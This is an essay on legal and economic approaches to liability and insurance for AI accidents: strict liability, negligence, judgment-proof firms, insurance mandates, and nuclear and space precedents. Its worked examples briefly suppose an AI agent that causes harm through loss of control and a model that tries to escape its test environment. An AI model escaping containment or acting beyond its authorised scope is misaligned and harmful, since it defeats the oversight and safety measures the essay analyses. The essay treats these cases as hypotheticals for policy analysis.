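Strict liability for every use of AI would be harder to justify. If a chatbot gives bad advice about building a deck and the deck collapses, a court can apply existing law. Most supporters of strict liability therefore limit it to certain activities, models or kinds of harm.

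Developers that publish their models' weights also complain that they cannot monitor, repair or recall the copies. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, they would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that a copy or an altered version caused. Opponents could say that no small company would publish a capable model on those terms.

The institute could reply that the developer knew, when it chose to publish the model, that it could never recall it. The rule is also milder than it sounds because it covers only foreseeable harm. However, the bill's general rule covers all catastrophic harm from a frontier model and has no such time limit. A victim in the sixth year would argue that the general rule still applied, so a legislature that wanted a real five-year limit would need to redraft the bill.

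The last objection concerns deliberate misuse of a lawful product. A developer may ask why it should pay when a criminal uses its model to attack a power station, since the maker of a kitchen knife does not pay for a stabbing.

Courts have sometimes made the owner of a dangerous thing pay for a criminal's act. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves in Alaska blew up a store of explosives to hide their theft. The state's supreme court ruled that the companies responsible for the explosives were strictly liable for the damage, because theft and deliberate explosions are part of the danger of keeping explosives. In English law, by contrast, an owner sued under *Rylands* can usually avoid liability by showing that a stranger caused the escape and that the owner could not reasonably have guarded against it.

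The Alaskan approach fits cases where thieves steal a model from a laboratory, since the developer was in charge of its security. It fits less well when a customer buys lawful access and lies about how they will use it. The developer's case is strongest when the model only helped the criminal do something they could have done almost as easily with a search engine. The developer should then argue that the model did not cause the harm, which remains a defence even under strict liability.

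## Choosing a liability rule for its effect on safety

A liability rule affects accidents as well as compensation, because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. A legislator therefore needs to know how each rule would change what the firm does before its next test. Economists have studied this since the 1970s, using a simple model of accidents.

### One deployment, three levels of care

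Suppose a developer is about to deploy an agent that could shut down a hospital chain and do $100 million of harm. The developer could take no care, moderate care (checking the agent's network access and setting alarms), or high care (also paying a team to watch the agent day and night).

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a survey by the Harvard economist who developed much of the theory, assumes that society wants to minimise the sum of spending on care and expected harm. If a firm spends x on care, and an accident then has probability p(x) and does harm h, the best level of care is the x that minimises x + p(x)h.

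| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m |
| Moderate | $2m | 4% | $4m | $6m |
| High | $6m | 1% | $1m | $7m |

Moderate care is best. High care prevents more accidents, but it costs an extra $4 million and avoids only $3 million of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for care and for all the harm, so its costs are the totals in the last column and it chooses moderate care. Under negligence, a court that treats moderate care as reasonable will make the firm pay damages only if it takes less care than that. The firm can spend $2 million and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to pay $10 million in damages, so it again chooses moderate care. The remaining $4 million of expected harm falls on the firm under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

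To apply strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm. The negligence result depends on the court also knowing what each precaution costs and how much safer it makes the agent. If the court mistakenly demanded high care, the firm could spend $6 million on precautions and be safe from claims, or spend $2 million and expect to pay $4 million in damages. Since the expected cost is the same, it might well choose the first, which wastes money on excessive precautions.

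Liability also matters more when the victim is not a customer. Customers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it, and Shavell shows that if they knew each firm's risks perfectly, firms would take proper care without any liability. A hospital that never bought the agent can't put this pressure on the developer.

### Deployments that are not worth the risk

Now suppose the deployment earns the firm $5 million and benefits nobody else. Even with the best level of care, it costs society $6 million, so it should not go ahead.

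A firm might make $3 million from an activity after spending $2 million on care, while the victims of its accidents could expect to lose $4 million. Under negligence, the firm would owe nothing for those accidents and could keep its profit. Strict liability would stop the activity, because the firm would have to cover the victims' losses and would expect to lose $1 million. Shavell set out this difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A negligence court examines how carefully a firm did something, and rarely whether it should have done it less often or not at all. A judge can much more easily decide that one test lacked an alarm than that a firm should have run 3,000 tests instead of 5,000.

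Courts also have trouble assessing precautions that leave no trace, such as how attentively an engineer reads the alerts on her screen. Under negligence, the firm gains nothing from encouraging care that a court can't observe. Under strict liability, the firm benefits from that care because it pays less in damages when there are fewer accidents.

The argument against the deployment changes if others also benefit from it, a concern Ramakrishnan raises about safety tests. If it also saved other companies $3 million, it would be worth $8 million in all, and strict liability would block a useful deployment unless the government paid the firm at least $1 million towards it.

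Strict liability can also make victims less careful. A hospital that is sure of full compensation has less financial reason to install security updates, though it has other reasons to protect its patients. Legislators can largely solve this by letting courts refuse or reduce damages when the victim was careless.

### When carelessness is hard to prove

In the original example, a careless firm always lost in court. Suppose instead that victims can prove carelessness only 15% of the time, perhaps because the firm holds the records and hands over redacted copies.

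A firm that takes no care now expects to pay 10% × 15% × $100 million, or $1.5 million. Moderate care costs $2 million, so the firm takes none, and the total cost to society rises from $6 million to $10 million. In this example, a negligence rule leads the firm to take moderate care only if victims succeed more than 20% of the time. Rules that force firms to disclose evidence, like those in the EU's product liability directive, can help by raising victims' success rate.

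Strict liability still produces moderate care because victims don't have to prove carelessness, though they do have to prove whose agent caused the harm. If they could do that only 15% of the time, strict liability would also fail to produce moderate care, because the firm would expect to pay $1.5 million if it took no care and $2.6 million for moderate care plus the remaining damages.

When injurers often escape liability, Shavell would divide the damages by the chance of being held liable. If that chance is 15%, a firm that victims identify would owe about $667 million for $100 million of harm. In theory this restores the right incentive, but only if the firm can pay the full amount.

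### When the firm cannot pay

Suppose victims can prove everything, but the firm has only $30 million. It is judgment-proof beyond that amount, so it treats a $100 million accident as a $30 million one. The table gives the firm's expected costs.

| Care | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3m | $3m |
| Moderate | $3.2m | $2m |
| High | $6.3m | $6m |

The firm takes no care under strict liability but moderate care under negligence. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) explains why negligence works better here. Under negligence, a firm that takes proper care avoids liability completely, while under strict liability, care only makes liability less likely. In this example, strict liability induces moderate care only if the firm has more than about $33 million, and negligence does so only if it has more than $20 million.

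Care effectively costs a firm slightly less than it spends, because the firm could have lost that money in bankruptcy anyway. Here that would lower the cost of moderate care under strict liability from $3.2 million to $3.12 million, which is still too much.

Negligence can also lose its advantage, since a young AI company may be both short of money and hard to investigate. If victims of the $30 million firm could prove carelessness only half the time, taking no care would cost the firm $1.5 million on average, so it would not spend $2 million on precautions. Negligence would lead this firm to take precautions only if victims succeeded more than two-thirds of the time.

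Whether an AI company is judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay, while startups such as Cohere and Mistral probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because it was unclear whether they could raise more money from investors after a disaster. These companies' finances change quickly, so the method is more useful than the particular results.

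A rich company can also arrange for a poor one to hold its risks. American oil and gas companies must seal a well when it stops producing, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells earning little were especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenue. Wells that changed hands produced similar amounts afterwards, but their new owners were less likely to seal them.

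An AI developer could similarly move its riskiest tests into a subsidiary with little money. The obvious answer is to make the parent company liable too, as courts sometimes do when a company has abused its corporate structure. Shavell favours extending liability to the parent where it has money at stake and can control what the subsidiary does.

### A home state that counts only harm at home

The same arithmetic applies to governments. Suppose that $30 million of the $100 million of harm would fall in the firm's home state and $70 million abroad. The home state can require moderate care, and it counts the $2 million the firm would spend as a cost to its own economy.

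If the state counts only harm at home, it expects to lose $3 million without the requirement and $3.2 million with it, so it does not impose the requirement. The $30 million firm takes no care for the same reason. If the state also had to pay for the harm abroad, it would expect to lose $10 million without the requirement and $6 million with it, so it would require moderate care.

This is the argument from incentives for a treaty like the Space Liability Convention. Such a treaty would also affect which deployments the state allows, because a state that had to pay for all the harm would have no reason to permit the deployment that earns only $5 million.

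Due diligence might achieve part of this. A state that required moderate care would owe nothing for accidents abroad, while one that did not would risk a claim for $70 million. In this example, even a 3% chance of losing such a claim would be enough to make the state require moderate care, because it is already close to doing so. If only $10 million of the harm fell at home and $90 million abroad, the chance would have to be about 16%. Governments could reasonably think the real chance is lower than that, given the doubts about whether the duty covers AI.

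One reply is that a state has a stronger reason to conceal an accident if it must pay more in damages. Suppose State A's regulator learns that a local firm's agent caused the accident, and the foreign victims do not know whose agent it was. Admitting it would cost State A $70 million. If foreign investigators would find out only a quarter of the time, silence would cost $17.5 million on average. A treaty could demand four times the damages from a state that concealed an accident, but governments would be reluctant to sign it, and concealment is hard to prove. Requiring firms to notify foreign victims directly would be more practical, because the victims would not have to depend on a government with a reason to stay silent.

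States may also refuse to join. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that agreement on binding liability faces large political and economic barriers while governments treat AI as an arms race. Two states might still agree if each hosts one such deployment and 70% of the harm from each deployment falls on the other state. Without a treaty, neither would require care, and each would expect to lose $10 million. With one, each would expect to bear $6 million. A state that hosts many developers and expects little harm from foreign agents would lose from a treaty, however, and would probably stay out.

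### Compulsory insurance

To make strict liability work for the $30 million firm, a legislator could require the firm to insure against the full $100 million. If the insurer can see the firm's precautions, a fair premium is $10 million with no care, $4 million with moderate care and $1 million with high care. Adding the cost of care gives the totals in the first table, so the firm chooses moderate care and drops the deployment that earns only $5 million.

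The firm would probably not buy this insurance voluntarily. Seventy per cent of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims, because the firm has only $30 million to lose.

Insurance can make a firm less careful if the insurer cannot see what precautions it takes. Suppose a firm has $40 million in assets and is strictly liable for the harm it causes. Without insurance, it has a reason to take moderate care, because its total expected cost is then $3.6 million, compared with $4 million if it takes no care. If it must buy full cover at a price that ignores its precautions, it has no financial reason to take any. A large enough deductible, the part of each loss that the firm pays itself, would restore that reason, and in this case $35 million would be enough.

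AI insurers could probably check whether a test machine has an internet connection, whether an alarm works and who is on call. They would find it much harder to tell whether a new model is likely to try to escape its test environment. Insurance is therefore likely to improve containment more than it improves the models.

Requiring every firm to have $100 million before it deploys the agent is simpler, but it would exclude a startup that could easily pay for the expected harm of $4 million. Direct safety regulation avoids this problem because a regulator can order moderate care whatever the firm's wealth, provided the regulator knows which precautions are worth having. But a firm that only has to follow the rules does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so it may deploy the agent even when doing so is not worth the risk.

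Trout recommends requiring the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, but not everyday claims. The insurer would ideally be a mutual, owned by its policyholders, so each developer would have a reason to care whether the others were safe. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up an insurer that covered only itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has a commercial interest in the idea, but a mutual makes sense in an industry whose members know more about the dangers than any outside insurer does.

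### Caps and pooled funds in nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual model for accidents too large for one company to cover. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 arranges compensation in two layers. The operator of a large reactor buys private insurance, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute, up to roughly $158 million per reactor. Together the layers come to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has to decide what to do.

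If a reactor accident caused $2 billion in damage, for example, insurance would pay the first $500 million. The operators of about 95 reactors would share the other $1.5 billion, or about $16 million per reactor. Operators that had nothing to do with the accident would also have to pay, so they all have a financial reason to want every plant in the country to be safe.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, calls the nuclear liability system a successful precedent and proposes something similar for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Developers would be strictly liable up to a limit and would have to carry insurance. Their liability would be exclusive, so victims could not sue anybody else. This would make claims simpler but protect even a reckless deployer.

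"Successful" may be too strong a word for the American nuclear liability system, which has covered only one major reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million, and the system has never had to use its shared layer. It has worked well for moderate losses but remains untested for very large ones.

The cap also reduces safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the arrangement ensures quick payment but does nothing to limit the damage an accident can do. In the model, a firm whose liability is capped at $30 million behaves like one that has only $30 million. Under strict liability, a cap below about $33 million would give the firm no reason to take moderate care. A cap is easier to defend if inspectors enforce safety rules, as they do at nuclear plants.

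A pooled fund can discourage care if every member contributes the same amount. Suppose ten developers contribute equally to a fund that pays for all their accidents. One of them spends $2 million on moderate care, which saves the fund $6 million in expected claims. If the fund lowers everyone's contribution equally, that developer gets back only $600,000 and is $1.4 million worse off. The fund should therefore charge careful members less.

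### State backstops and rocket launches

In 1988, the US Congress created a government backstop for commercial space launches. A launch company must insure against the largest loss to outsiders that regulators think reasonably likely, up to $500 million. If an accident costs more, the government can cover the next $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989, as long as Congress provides the money. The company is responsible for anything above that.

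For instance, if regulators required $100 million of insurance and a rocket did $800 million of damage to a town, the insurer would pay $100 million and the government could pay the remaining $700 million.

The company has little financial reason to prevent the part of the loss that the government covers. Safety regulation partly makes up for this, because regulators examine the risk to the public before they grant the licence the company needs. A government backstop for AI without such a review would mostly subsidize dangerous deployments.

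Tran also asks why taxpayers should support private risks of this kind when AI, unlike vaccines, does not always provide a clear public benefit. Governments could respond by charging firms for the protection. In the model, if State A promised to cover losses above $30 million, the promise would be worth $7 million to a firm's victims if the firm took no care and $2.8 million if it took moderate care. If State A charged the firm these amounts, the firm could save $4.2 million in fees by spending $2 million on care. The government would need to judge the firm's precautions accurately, which is also difficult for private insurers.

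### Punitive damages for near misses

Some disasters would be too large for any insurer, and possibly any government, to cover. A court can't make a firm pay for such a disaster, so ordinary damages do little to discourage the firm from taking the risk.

*Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and wider use of punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss). Courts would use punitive damages to deal with uninsurable risks, including after near misses, which are smaller accidents that could have been far worse.

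Suppose a test has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 million per test, but the firm ignores nearly all of it because it could never pay $1 trillion. The same test has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident, like the $3 million hospital crash, through the same loss of control. If a court added $100 million in punitive damages to each smaller accident, the firm would expect to pay an extra $1 million per test, which would give it a reason to guard against the disaster.

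Damages set this way depend on the probability of disaster, which nobody knows. If it were one in 100 million, the right amount would be $1 million instead of $100 million. Experts whose estimates of the probability differ by a factor of 100 would therefore disagree about the damages by the same factor.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, so a firm that was merely unlucky would not pay them. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional, and a $100 million award would be 33 times compensation of $3 million. A legislature could change the first rule but not the second. A firm that expects a $100 million penalty for a near miss also has a strong reason not to report it, so the proposal would need reporting duties and protection for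 whistleblowers.

### What insurers cover now

All of these plans except punitive damages and direct regulation require someone willing to sell insurance or cover the losses. Much of the current insurance for AI accidents is unintended. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks is "silent", meaning that their policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. For example, a doctor's malpractice policy may cover a mistake she makes with an AI system, even though the insurer never set a price for that risk.

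Some insurers now exclude AI from their coverage, and Trout describes a growing number of these exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has drafted exclusions for generative AI that they can add to general liability policies. The gaps in coverage are wider for catastrophes. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays on each claim. A policy with a $5 million limit per claim would pay at most $5 million for one data breach, even if it led to 50 lawsuits.

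Insurers disagree about what should happen next. Anat Lior, who teaches law and advises the insurer Relm, told Douglas that she does not expect AI exclusions to spread as cyber exclusions did, because so many policyholders now use AI for so many purposes. She expects insurers to adapt their existing policies, but probably only after a large loss.

Lior also favours strict liability for now and a return to negligence later. She compares AI to early cars, whose makers and drivers had not yet worked out basic safety measures. Once developers have found the equivalent of seat belts, courts will know what to expect of a careful firm. This fits the model well, since negligence works only when a court can identify the right level of care. Legislators who followed her advice would also have to deal with firms that can't pay damages, because strict liability fails for them sooner than negligence does.

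The hospital can't be sure that the firm's insurance will pay for the $3 million loss. The policy might cover it, exclude it because an AI agent caused it, or be unclear enough for the insurer to contest the claim for years. Compulsory insurance could help if the law also specified what the policy had to cover.

### Evidence from fuel tanks and oil wells

The best evidence on liability and insurance comes from industries where small companies can cause expensive pollution. In the late 1980s, the American government required owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to cover the leaks. Owners typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whether it was old steel or a new tank that would not rust.

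By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its own, and tank owners there had to buy private insurance, which cost more for tanks that were likely to leak.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) compared leaks from underground fuel tanks in Michigan and neighbouring states over 14 years. After Michigan ended its public fund for cleaning up leaks, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to the states that kept their funds, because owners replaced or closed risky tanks before they leaked. Michigan had over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years as a result, which saved around $400 million.

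The study's design is fairly convincing. Almost every owner used the public fund where there was one, so the results don't simply reflect careful owners choosing private insurance and careless ones staying with the state. Michigan also expected worse leaks than its neighbours when it closed its fund, so its improvement probably wasn't due to safer tanks at the start.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) tested the judgment-proof problem more directly, using Texas records to examine a 2001 rule that made it harder for oil and gas companies to escape liability through bankruptcy. The rule required companies to buy insurance for damage beyond what they could pay themselves. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small companies afterwards broke water protection rules noticeably less often, while large companies hardly changed. Some small companies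 cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry.

Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records, but Boomhower found that some expensive production stopped altogether. That production may have cost society more than it was worth, which would make it a real counterpart to the deployment that earns $5 million and costs $6 million.

*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) found that insurance could lead tank owners to take the right amount of care when neither fines after a leak nor compulsory safety measures would. Fines failed because small companies could avoid them by declaring bankruptcy.

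These findings support requiring small AI firms to buy insurance, but they apply only partly to AI. Insurers could inspect a fuel tank's age and materials, and thousands of leaks a year gave them good data for setting prices. Insurers have far fewer AI accidents to learn from, and a new model may behave differently from the one before it. The typical leak also cost about $125,000 to clean up, so the Michigan results are weak evidence about catastrophes.

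The Texas results suggest that compulsory insurance would not have prevented the best-known AI incidents of 2026. The companies behind them could easily have paid for the damage, like the large drillers that did not change their behaviour when Texas required insurance. For companies of that size, the liability rule itself and how often victims can prove a claim probably matter more. Stricter insurance rules could also push small AI firms out of the market, as they did with small drillers in Texas. Whether that is a benefit or a loss depends on whether those firms were dangerous or merely small.

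Neither study compares strict liability with negligence, because Michigan and Texas changed who provided the money and what it cost but did not change what victims had to prove. The case for one rule over the other therefore still rests mostly on the model.

Evidence on innovation is more mixed. Trout cites a 1993 study of American manufacturers by Viscusi and Moore, which found that moderate liability costs were associated with more spending on research and very high costs with less. One explanation is that firms facing some liability look for safer designs, while firms facing too much give up on new products. Trout also cites research that found greater liability had little or no effect on product safety.

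Those studies concern harm to customers, who can also punish a dangerous manufacturer by buying elsewhere. The hospital chain has no such power over the developer, so liability may improve safety more here than the product studies suggest. The innovation results are a reason to avoid very large damages, but they do not show how much liability it would take to reduce useful AI research.
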